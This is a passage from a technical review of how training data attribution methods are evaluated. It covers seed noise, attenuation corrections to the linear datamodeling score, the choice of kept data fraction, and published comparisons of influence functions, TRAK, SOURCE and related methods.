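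2. A subset that contains one example has slightly less room for any other. The covariance between two inclusions is therefore slightly negative, at −α(1 − α)/(N − 1).
3. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(F)=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{N}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar a)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean effect. Only differences between the effects matter, since all the subsets have the same size.

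The factor α(1 − α) is largest at α = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at α = 0.99 and about 0.00002 for leave-one-out on CIFAR-10. If the effects of the 50,000 training images on a query's log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented number), the log-odds would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 across random halves of the data, 0.22 across subsets that keep 99%, and 0.01 across subsets that lack one image.

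### Seed noise remains when the data hardly changes

Seed noise is present even at α = 1, where there is only one possible subset and the variance due to the data is zero. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error in predicting a single run's output into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_\xi\big[(g(S)-f(S,\xi))^2\big]=\big(g(S)-F(S)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_\xi\big(f(S,\xi)\big).$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but no method that predicts from the data alone can reduce the second.

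Training noise can easily be larger than the effect of a single example. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the effect of each training image on each test image, using 150 handwritten digits in one experiment and 500 CIFAR-10 images in another. They trained ten small networks with each image and ten without it, took five checkpoints from each run, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

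Much of the noise came from the initial weights. When Nguyen and colleagues kept these fixed and varied only the composition of the training batches, the average p-values fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger models were noisier, and a fine-tuned vision transformer had an average p-value of 0.79 on the digits even with its initial weights fixed. Consistent effects between pairs of images were rare. An effect may still exist where the p-value is high, because ten runs may be too few to detect it.

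Seed noise can be a problem even when many training examples are removed. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) retrained flow-matching image generators without whole clusters of training images and identified the cluster whose removal most affected each generated image. This cluster was the same across different training seeds only 25% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance.

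### The attenuation formula

An LDS evaluation compares a method's predictions with the average output over R seeds, which still contains some noise. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of F across subsets, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the seed noise in a single run. If the noise is independent of the predictions, it doesn't change their covariance with the output. But it raises the variance of the average output from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

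$$\text{measured Pearson correlation}=\frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Charles Spearman described this *attenuation* in 1904. Vary and colleagues applied it to the LDS and measured λ on three tasks at α = 0.5. They trained 12,000 networks for CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and 8,000 for each of the two language tasks (400 subsets with 20 seeds each). The table shows the median λ over queries and the factor by which it would lower a Pearson correlation.

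| Task | λ | Factor, 1 seed | Factor, 5 seeds | Factor, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, seed noise has more than three times the variance of the effect the evaluator wants to measure, even when half the training data is removed. With the usual five seeds, a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.77. If the same λ applies to the experiments of Park and colleagues, TRAK's LDS of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.35 without seed noise.

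The language models may be less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, though the tasks differ in other ways too. The WikiText-2 figure is not fully comparable with the others because that experiment used the same seeds for every subset and excluded any shift that a seed caused in all subsets alike.

The formula is for the Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS normally uses Spearman. If the predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution, the two are related by

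$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\Big(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\Big).$$

This is close to a straight line, so nearly the same factor applies to both. Vary and colleagues found the relation accurate to within 0.006 on average in the settings they tested, after allowing for the finite number of subsets.

### Correcting for seed noise and too few subsets

An evaluator can estimate the size of the training noise and correct for it instead of averaging it away. Vary and colleagues' method for doing this needs at least two seeds per subset.

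1. For each subset, calculate the variance of the outputs across seeds. The mean of these variances over all subsets estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
2. Calculate the variance of the average outputs across subsets, and subtract the estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This gives an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$.
3. Divide the covariance between predictions and average outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions and by the estimate of $\sigma_F$.

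In the earlier toy example with five subsets and two runs on each, the variance across seeds averages 0.056. The subsets' average outputs have a variance of 0.893, so the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ is 0.893 − 0.056/2 = 0.865. The correction raises the Pearson correlation only from 0.90 to 0.91, because the invented outputs have little noise (λ ≈ 0.06).

Without the correction, the evaluator must divide a fixed number of training runs between seeds and subsets. More seeds per subset reduce the attenuation but leave fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Even with the best division, the paper's bound on the error falls only with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, the evaluator can keep two seeds per subset and spend all further runs on new subsets. Halving the bound then takes four times as many runs. On CIFAR-10, correcting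 with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds.

Someone comparing a new method with published results may want the attenuated five-seed score itself. Vary and colleagues estimated it from two seeds per subset by removing the attenuation, then adding back the amount that five seeds would leave. Across the three tasks, this matched the accuracy of averaging over five seeds directly, with two to five times fewer training runs.

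The number of subsets, M, causes a separate bias. If ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets, its expected value in a sample of M is

$$\frac{(M-2)\rho+3\tau}{M+1}.$$

Here τ is Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions rank correctly minus the share that they rank incorrectly. For weak correlations, τ is typically about two thirds of ρ, so the sample value is too low by about ρ/(M + 1). That is 1% of the score with 100 subsets, but 20% with four. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces random error but leaves this bias in place. Solving for ρ gives an unbiased estimate,

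$$\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2},$$

where $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\tau$ are the sample values.

Using this estimate for TRAK on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues got a typical error of 3.2% of the score from four subsets. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary calculation with 96. They had averaged each output over 40 seeds and the score over 2,000 queries, so little error from other sources remained. An unbiased estimate from a single query can still be far off. In the toy example, $\hat\rho$ is 0.8 and $\hat\tau$ is 0.6, so the corrected value is exactly 1, even though the method ranked two pairs of subsets incorrectly.

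### Extrapolating to other fractions

Vary and colleagues measured λ only at α = 0.5. As an illustration, hold the effects of the examples and the seed noise fixed while α changes. The variance formula then gives

$$\lambda(\alpha)=\lambda(0.5)\times\frac{0.25}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The table applies this to the two tasks with independent seeds, both of which have 50,000 training examples. The last column gives the number of seeds per subset needed to match the attenuation at α = 0.5 with five seeds. This number doesn't depend on λ.

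| α | λ, CIFAR-10 | Factor with 5 seeds, CIFAR-10 | Factor with 5 seeds, QNLI | Seeds needed per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 87 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 126 |
| Leave-one-out | 43,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 62,500 |

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.99, a perfect method would get a correlation of only about 0.23. With 100 subsets, raising that to the level at α = 0.5 would take about 12,600 training runs instead of 500, and leave-one-out would take more than six million. Training noise would matter much less for fine-tuned BERT, where a perfect method's correlation at α = 0.99 would be close to the one for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5.

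The real curves could be steeper or flatter. If many training examples are redundant, their effects shrink as α approaches 1, which makes the effect of the data even smaller. Seed noise may also change when networks train on more data. However, Bae and colleagues found a significant drop in LDS at leave-one-out, which they take as a sign that reliable ground truth is hard to obtain there.

The correction for seed noise can't fully solve this problem because it requires an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. In the CIFAR-10 illustration at α = 0.99, the choice of data accounts for only about 5% of the variance of the five-seed averages. With 100 subsets, the estimate of this total variance has a random error of around 14%, so the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ for a single query would often be negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ fall below a quarter of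 the observed variance, so their correction could at most double the score. Undoing a factor of 0.23 requires multiplying the score by more than four.

### What noise does to a comparison of methods

For a given query, λ depends on the training process and the subsets, not on the attribution method. Independent seed noise therefore multiplies every method's expected Pearson correlation by the same factor. Suppose two methods have noise-free correlations of 0.5 and 0.4. In the CIFAR-10 illustration with five seeds, these become about 0.39 and 0.31 at α = 0.5, and 0.12 and 0.09 at α = 0.99. The better method still scores higher, but the gap falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

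With 100 subsets, chance moves the correlation for one query by about 0.1 in either direction. Averaging over queries reduces this error, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because every query uses the same training runs. An evaluation near the full dataset can therefore easily rank two methods in the wrong order by chance. But if one method repeatedly scores higher at α = 0.5 and another at α = 0.99, independent seed noise is not enough to explain the difference.

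However, the LDS is an average over queries, and λ differs between queries. Noise lowers the average score more for a method that does best on noisy queries than for one that does best on stable queries. In principle, this could reverse the order of the two methods' average scores, even though noise does not reverse their expected order on any single query.

Noise in the attribution scores can more easily reverse the ranking of two methods, because methods differ in how noisy their scores are and in how many networks they average over. Vary and colleagues found that, with E networks, this noise multiplies the correlation by a factor of the same form, $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$, where c is the method's own ratio of noise to signal. They could usually predict a large ensemble's LDS to within 0.01 from two members.

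### Leave-one-out effects are small but real

Some researchers have concluded that influence functions don't work for neural networks, based on low correlations with leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that such results may only reflect noise. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, then retrained it with one example removed at a time, using independent seeds for the original and retrained models. They predicted the effect of each removal by differentiating through every step of training.

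Across individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The distributions of outputs overlapped almost completely, whichever example was left out of training. But their means differed slightly, and the method predicted these differences well. With hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9. The improvement came from reducing noise in both means, since more seeds also made the predicted means more precise.

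This shows that leave-one-out effects can exist and be predictable even when they can't be detected in single runs. But the result covers only one query and a small network trained for just 580 steps. Nguyen and colleagues, in contrast, found no correlation between average leave-one-out effects and an influence function's average estimates in a small image classifier. They had far fewer runs and used a cruder estimate of the slopes, either of which could explain the difference.

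Estimating one example's effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes leave-one-out effects averaged over seeds as a principled target, but prefers the LDS because removing groups of examples gives more stable results.

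Bae and colleagues collect other objections to using leave-one-out as the ground truth. It takes a lot of computation, and its classical definition assumes a unique optimum, which neural networks generally don't have. Some researchers have instead continued training the final model without the example, but the result may mostly reflect the extra training. Retraining from scratch and averaging over seeds avoids this ambiguity, but noise is still a problem.

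*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) raises an objection that would remain even with unlimited seeds. A training example's true leave-one-out effect can be close to zero even when the test example is an exact copy of it, though one might expect it to be the most influential example. This happens when the training example is far from the boundary between classes and surrounded by many similar examples, as with the two duplicates earlier. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete that one example needs the leave-one-out effect, while someone looking for all the data that supports a prediction may prefer average effects at a lower α.

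### Using the same seeds for every subset

The seed-count calculation assumes that every training run has its own seed. If the evaluator uses the same R seeds for every subset, some of the noise cancels. Write the output of one run as

$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+u(\xi)+v(S,\xi),$$

where u is a shift that the seed causes in every subset alike, and v is the rest of the seed's effect, which differs between subsets. Since u raises or lowers all the subsets together, it doesn't affect their ranking. Only v is left as noise.

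Near the full dataset, the benefit of sharing seeds depends on how smoothly training responds to small changes in the data. If removing a few examples barely alters a run, v shrinks along with the effect of the data, and λ need not grow as α approaches 1. If removing them changes the run substantially, v stays large and sharing seeds helps little.

*LoRIF* used shared seeds to measure leave-one-out effects in GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and again without each of 50 randomly chosen passages, using 50 seeds each time for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each seed, all runs had the same initial weights and the same batches, apart from the missing passage. The predictions of the paper's own method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also uses compressed gradients.

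These scores are far from perfect, but they show that an evaluation at α ≈ 0.999 can detect a signal with 50 seeds. The two methods ranked in the same order as at α = 0.5. However, the reported confidence intervals reflect only the choice of queries, so they don't show whether the gap of 0.03 would persist with other missing passages or seeds.

### Evaluating one model instead of the average

An evaluator can go further and use the same seed for every run, as Ilyas and Engstrom did when they tested MAGIC. They call this *single-model* data attribution. Retraining once on each subset then gives the exact ground truth, so they could measure near-perfect scores at α = 0.99 without very many runs.

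But fixing the seed changes what the evaluation measures. The ordinary LDS tests predictions of how a new model would behave on average if trained on different data. Single-model evaluation tests predictions of how one particular model would have behaved if only its training data had been different. The first is more relevant to choosing data for future training, and the second to finding out why a particular model made a mistake.

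In the formula above, v is noise when an evaluation averages over seeds, but part of the ground truth when it uses a single model. A method that perfectly predicts average effects would therefore have a correlation below 1 when tested on a single model. If v has as much variance as F across subsets and is uncorrelated with it, the correlation would be $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Averaging over more seeds would not help, because the ground truth includes v and the method predicts only average effects.

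Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for predicting single models can also predict average effects perfectly if its predictions are averaged over many seeds. But a method that predicts only averages can't recover what would have happened to a particular model. High single-model scores from one run also don't guarantee a high score against an average over seeds, because the run's own v then acts as noise in the predictions.

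Averaging over seeds can also hide changes in how much outputs vary between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked subsets that kept 90% of the data by how much removing the other 10% changed the mean output, and again by how much it changed the variance. For two small networks, the top 10% of subsets in the two rankings overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about as much as expected by chance. Each ranking had only 20 subsets, and variance estimates from 50 seeds are noisy, so the true rankings may be more similar than this suggests. The ordinary LDS evaluates only the mean, so a method doesn't score higher for predicting that outputs would vary more between runs without certain data.

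## What published comparisons across fractions found

If influence functions do better near the full dataset and surrogates do better far from it, their LDS curves should cross as α changes. Several studies measured the LDS at more than one α and mostly found that the methods ranked in the same order. This is weak evidence against a crossing, because nearly all the methods they compared compute scores from a model trained on all the data, and none of the studies tested a well-fitted datamodel against an influence function on both sides of the expected crossing.

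### The SOURCE sweep

Bae and colleagues varied α to test SOURCE, their own attribution method. It approximates the calculation that MAGIC does exactly, using only a few saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments, usually three, and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. Suppose a segment has K steps with learning rate η. In a direction where the loss has curvature σ, SOURCE multiplies an example's gradient by

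$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

An influence function multiplies the gradient's component in a direction with curvature σ by 1/σ, which assumes that training has reached the minimum. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this multiplier and SOURCE's are both 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. In a direction with curvature 0.01, SOURCE's is 9.5 and the influence function's is 100, because 100 steps are too few to get far along such a flat direction. The SOURCE multiplier is close to $1/(\sigma+\frac{1}{\eta K})$, so with a single segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with *damping* (a constant added to the curvature before inverting it) that depends on the length of training. With several segments, the effect of an early segment also shrinks during later ones, because further training undoes changes in sharply curved directions.

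In the sweep, Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and representation similarity. TracIn sums the products of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient at several checkpoints, without an inverse Hessian. Representation similarity compares two examples' activations in the network's last hidden layer. Each method used checkpoints from a single training run. For each α, they drew 100 subsets and trained 5 to 100 models on each, depending on the task, so each point on a curve took 500 to 10,000 training runs.

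SOURCE had the highest LDS at every α except leave-one-out, where all methods' scores dropped sharply. Bae and colleagues describe the rankings as typically consistent across α, so they tested their remaining tasks only at α = 0.5. Their wording allows for some changes in ranking, but they don't say which methods, if any, changed places.

The drop at leave-one-out is the opposite of what expansion error alone would produce, but seed noise can explain it. In the earlier CIFAR-10 extrapolation, even a perfect method would get a correlation of only about 0.02 at leave-one-out with 20 seeds per subset. Bae and colleagues also tested a linear regression that predicts concrete strength and a logistic regression on diabetes data, solving both exactly for the full dataset and every subset so that there was no seed noise. In this test, the LDS of influence functions rose with α and stayed high at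 leave-one-out. This confirms the expected pattern for influence functions, at least for linear models.

When they trained the same two models for only three epochs, SOURCE beat influence functions at every α they tested. They also varied the number of epochs at α = 0.9, and the gap narrowed as training continued. In neural networks, undertraining reversed the order of TracIn and influence functions. TracIn did better at α = 0.5 on two tasks with corrupted labels and three epochs of training, although influence functions had done better on the fully trained networks.

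### Half-data methods at α = 0.5

Every method in the sweep used a single run on the full dataset, so the sweep tests how well scores computed at α = 1 carry over to smaller subsets, but not whether scores from networks trained on half the data would do better on those subsets. Elsewhere in the paper, Bae and colleagues tested two methods that use such half-data networks, but only at α = 0.5. The table gives the LDS for these tests on about 6,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The multi-network scores use ten networks, except for Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which uses 512.

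| Method | Data used to train each network in the multi-network version | LDS, one network | LDS, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | All | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| EK-FAC influence function | All | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | All | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | Half | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages (Feldman and Zhang) | Half | – | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | All | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Both half-data methods scored well below the influence function at α = 0.5, where they should have had an advantage. The difference of averages probably scored low because 512 networks are too few for 6,000 training examples. By the formula in the section on surrogates, the cosine between its scores and the correct ones could be at most about 0.28, even if the output were perfectly additive and free of seed noise. As long as this estimator's LDS is low, it grows roughly with the square root of the number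 of networks. The estimator would therefore need at least 512 × (0.30/0.11)² ≈ 3,800 networks to match the single-network influence function, and at least 8,600 to match the ten-network version.

TRAK's settings may have lowered its scores. Bae and colleagues projected the gradients to 4,096 dimensions and used no damping. With only about 6,000 examples, inverting the resulting matrix can greatly amplify errors in some directions.

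CIFAR-10 may be an exception to the stable order. In the comparison of ten-network ensembles at α = 0.5, SOURCE came first on every task except CIFAR-10. But it did best on CIFAR-10 in another test, which removed each method's top-scoring images from the full dataset and counted how many queries the retrained network got wrong. This could mean SOURCE has an advantage when the training set is closer to the full dataset. However, the amount of data removed isn't the only difference between the tests, since the removal test depends only on each method's highest scores, while the LDS uses all of them.

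### Damping at three fractions

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, studied how the settings of attribution methods affect the LDS. In one experiment, increasing the damping of an influence function from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS. They also found that TRAK does poorly with many projected dimensions and little damping, as in the FashionMNIST comparison, but that more dimensions led to a higher LDS when the damping was well chosen.

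They then measured the LDS at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 over a range of damping values. The LDS changed with α, but the curve of LDS against damping kept a similar shape. Their rule for choosing the damping uses only gradients from the model trained on all the data, so it gives the same value for every α. The similar curves suggest that using the same damping does little harm for α between 0.25 and 0.75.

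The correlation formula from earlier explains how the curve's level can change while its shape stays the same. The damping affects only the cosine between the scores and the average effects. The interaction share and the attenuation from seed noise don't depend on the damping, so they scale the whole curve. If the average effects a(α) point in the same direction at two values of α, the two curves for a query are exact multiples of each other. The curves that Wang and colleagues measured are therefore consistent with average effects whose direction changes little between 0.25 and 0.75, but they don't prove it, because the direction could change in ways that no amount of damping would capture.

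The best damping may also change too little to notice. In the earlier example of a ridge penalty, the correct multiplier at α was about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha h+\mu}=\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{h+\mu/\alpha},$$

where h is the curvature of the data and μ the penalty. Apart from the constant factor 1/α, which doesn't affect the LDS, this is an influence function at the full dataset with μ/α in place of μ. Going from α = 0.75 to α = 0.25 triples the best value. That is a small shift on a curve that covers several powers of ten.

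Wang and colleagues did not report whether the ranking of methods changed with α. If the best settings are similar at every α, a badly tuned method will do badly at all of them, so a stable ranking may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each method.

### Bayesian influence functions on small subsets

The only change of order that any of these studies reports across kept fractions is small and hard to interpret. It comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Their method avoids the inverse Hessian by sampling many sets of parameters near the trained ones. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together across these samples, the method infers that the example helps with the query. Its score is

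$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i(\theta),f_q(\theta)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example i, $f_q$ is the loss on the query, and θ varies over the samples.

One study trained a small network on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images and computed scores for a random part of them, the *attribution set*. It then retrained the network on 100 random subsets that kept on average 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the attribution set. It repeated the experiment with five seeds and compared its own method with EK-FAC, TRAK and *gradient similarity*, the plain product of two gradients.

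The main text says that the Bayesian method consistently outperformed EK-FAC when the retraining subsets were small, but the caption of the results figure describes the two methods only as matching. According to the caption, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead on smaller datasets and slightly behind on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both methods consistently outperformed TRAK and gradient similarity. Scores varied substantially between the five repetitions, although the two leading methods agreed closely within each one. The caption's description seems more accurate, so at most, two nearly equal methods swap rank by a small margin as the amount of data increases.

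The small and large subsets differed in more than the kept fraction. If the attribution set contains a tenth of the 47,500 images, for example, keeping half of it means retraining on about 2,375 images, or 5% of the original model's training data. The retrained models also made only one pass through their data, in batches of 1,024, while the original model made eight. Retraining on 2,375 images therefore took about three steps after a short warm-up, whereas keeping 70% of all the images would allow about 33. An advantage on small subsets could come from the kept fraction, the number of images or the length of training.

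The formula that Kreer and colleagues give for the LDS also differs from the usual one. It ranks the *queries* by loss within each subset and averages over subsets, whereas the ordinary LDS ranks the *subsets* for each query. The two can disagree completely, as this invented example shows:

| | Query A, subset 1 | Query A, subset 2 | Query B, subset 1 | Query B, subset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
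| Predicted loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The predictions correctly rank query B above query A on both subsets, so the formula gives a score of 1. But they rank the two subsets in the wrong order for each query, so the ordinary LDS is −1. If the experiment used the formula as written, its scores depend heavily on whether a method distinguishes hard queries from easy ones, and they aren't comparable with other LDS results.

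In theory, the two leading methods may give similar scores. Kreer and colleagues show that when the loss has a single well-defined minimum, the largest term in their score is the classical influence function, and the next term is smaller by a factor of roughly the number of training examples. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, but the scores may still be similar. Both methods also estimate slopes at the full dataset, so if their ranking changed with the fraction, it would not be a change in ranking between an influence function and a surrogate.

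The choice of model mattered more than the kept fraction. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model and evaluated at a kept fraction of 0.5, the Bayesian method scored 0.11, against 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for gradient similarity. They attribute the Bayesian method's lower score to the difficulty of sampling parameters in language models.

### Crediting contributors to image generators

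Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, compared scores based on retraining with gradient-based scores at three fractions. They wanted to give credit to the people behind the training data of diffusion models, which generate images. They therefore scored whole contributors instead of single images, and α is the share of contributors kept. The output was a property of the model's images in general, so each dataset had only one "query":

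- For 20 classes of CIFAR-100, each with its own labeler, it was the Inception Score, a measure of how clear and varied the images are.
- For photographs of 50 celebrities, it was demographic diversity.
- For paintings by 258 Post-Impressionist artists, it was the aesthetic score at the 90th percentile of the generated images.

Lin and colleagues estimated each contributor's Shapley value, which averages the contributor's effect over all fractions. To reduce the computation needed for retraining, they removed many of the original model's parameters, then briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on the data of each sampled group of contributors. They fit a regression to the results to get the scores. They sampled very small and very large groups most often, so with 20 contributors, a group of 19 is about five times as likely as a group of ten.

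The evaluation used three sets of 100 random subsets, with the full model retrained from scratch on each subset. The table gives some of the LDS values at α = 0.5.

| Scores | CIFAR classes | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Influence function (renormalized) | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
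| Best simple heuristic | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The heuristics are measures such as how closely a contributor's images resemble the generated ones, or how high the contributor's images score on aesthetics. Lin and colleagues report that the Shapley values also did best at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75.

Scores fitted to retrained models consistently did better, but the kept fraction may have little to do with it. The gradient-based methods attribute the loss on individual images, or a variant of it, and then add up the results for each contributor. The evaluation uses a different output, such as the diversity of all the generated images, and a method that attributes the wrong output can do badly at any α. TRAK also used only the original model, trained on all the data, instead of its usual ensemble of networks trained on half the data.

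Leave-one-out retraining is a fairer comparison because it measures the right output. It scored half as high as the Shapley values on the CIFAR classes and close to zero on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that a contributor's effect near the full dataset differs from its effect when half the others are missing. Another is noise, since removing one of 258 artists changes the model very little. An evaluation at α = 0.95 or above could show whether leave-one-out scores do better near the full dataset, but the highest α Lin and colleagues tested was 0.75.

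### Whether rankings flip

The table lists the studies that compared methods at several fractions, including Chen and colleagues' earlier comparison of exact slopes with SPELL, an approximation that takes less compute.

| Study | Kept fractions | Data behind the scores | Order of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | A range up to leave-one-out | All | Typically the same, with SOURCE first except at leave-one-out |
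| Kreer and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.7 of the attribution set | All | Two leading methods nearly tied, with a possible minor crossing |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Groups of all sizes for Shapley values, all the data for gradient-based methods | Shapley values always first |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.95, 0.99 | All | Exact slopes always ahead of SPELL |

None of these studies found the expected reversal, in which an influence function scores higher near the full dataset and a surrogate scores higher at α = 0.5. The reversal remains largely untested, because only Lin and colleagues included scores fitted to retrained models in their sweep, and they didn't test any α close to 1.

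Some parts of the expected pattern have direct support. Influence functions became more accurate near the full dataset in the exactly solved linear models, and so did MAGIC in neural networks with a fixed seed. In the simulated linear regression of Ilyas and colleagues, the best surrogate depended on how much data was removed, but the removals were targeted and all the competitors were datamodels. The claim that an influence function and a surrogate swap ranks as the fraction changes in an LDS evaluation of a neural network is still an inference from theory.

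The rankings are stable partly because many of the methods are similar. EK-FAC, TRAK and single-segment SOURCE all multiply two gradients by some version of an inverse curvature matrix, and the leading term of the Bayesian method has the same form. When they all use a network trained on the full dataset, they also extrapolate from the same point. They therefore tend to lose accuracy together as α falls.

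Large errors in the slopes also make a reversal less likely. Suppose that method A's scores have a cosine of 0.5 with the correct scores at α = 0.5, and method B's have a cosine of 0.3. Let c be the cosine between the correct scores at α = 0.5 and those at some higher α. The new correct scores then point partly in the old direction and partly in a new one at right angles to it. If A and B have cosines of $u_A$ and $u_B$ with the new direction, their cosines with the new correct scores are

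$$0.5\,c+u_A\sqrt{1-c^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\,c+u_B\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

Method B overtakes A only if $u_B-u_A$ is greater than $0.2\,c/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is about 0.41 when c = 0.9 and 0.98 when c = 0.98. If errors in the slopes are unrelated to how the correct scores change, both $u_A$ and $u_B$ are near zero, so A stays ahead. Chen and colleagues' results for SPELL fit this case. An exact influence function would be different, because the correct scores should align more closely with its scores as α approaches 1.

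The range of α tested also matters. In the case of two duplicates and one unique example, the leave-one-out scores overtook the α = 0.5 scores only at α ≈ 0.89, so an evaluation at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would have ranked the two sets of scores the same way each time. Evaluating only at leave-one-out doesn't solve this, because seed noise can hide the difference there.

A reversal seems most likely between a method with nearly exact slopes, such as MAGIC, and a datamodel fitted to hundreds of thousands of networks, each trained on half the data. Even that comparison would need care. In a fixed-seed test, MAGIC could score higher near the full dataset only because it models that particular training run and the datamodel doesn't.

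## Choosing, budgeting and reporting the kept fraction

An evaluator who copies the settings of a recent paper, or downloads a ready-made benchmark, will almost certainly test at α = 0.5. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, used it when they adapted TRAK to image generators, and so did *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), with 100 subsets for most models and 64 for diffusion models. Studies differ much more in the number of subsets (M) and the number of seeds per subset (R):

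| Study | α | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.5 | 64 | 3 |
| Bae and colleagues, after their sweep | 0.5 | 100 | 5 to 100 |
| Deng and colleagues, for the dattri library | 0.5 | 50 | 1 |
| *LoRIF* | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Vary and colleagues | 0.5 | 300 or 400 | 40 or 20 |

Bae and colleagues justify α = 0.5 by the stable rankings in their sweep. Most other papers state the value without justifying it. It has practical advantages, though they don't make it the right fraction for a particular use. If the effects of the examples stay the same size as α changes, the choice of data changes the output most at α = 0.5, so seed noise matters least there. Evaluators can also reuse existing models and results. For each benchmark, Deng and colleagues supply 100 models trained on random halves of the data, 50 for computing scores and 50 for evaluating them. Vary and colleagues have published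 their retraining results, all at α = 0.5. Anyone who prefers another fraction usually has to retrain models.

### Matching the fraction to the use

Suppose a publisher withdraws 200 of the 100,000 documents in a training set. The developer would retrain on 99.8% of the data, so the relevant scores are those for α near 1. If the developer instead wants to pick 10,000 documents to train a cheaper model, the relevant scores are closer to those for α = 0.1. A document that adds nothing to the full collection because a dozen others cover the same facts may still be worth including in the smaller one. For filtering out the worst tenth of the data, α = 0.9 is a natural choice.

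If seed noise means that an evaluation at α = 0.998 takes too much compute, the evaluator can remove larger units. For example, if the 100,000 documents come from 500 publishers with 200 documents each, dropping five random publishers at a time gives α = 0.99. In the extreme case where all of a publisher's documents have the same effect, the output varies √200 ≈ 14 times as much as it would from dropping 1,000 random documents. Dropping whole publishers also matches the decision better if publishers withdraw everything at once. Another option is to test at α = 0.9 and 0.95 and check whether the methods rank in the same order, though the order could still change closer to 1.

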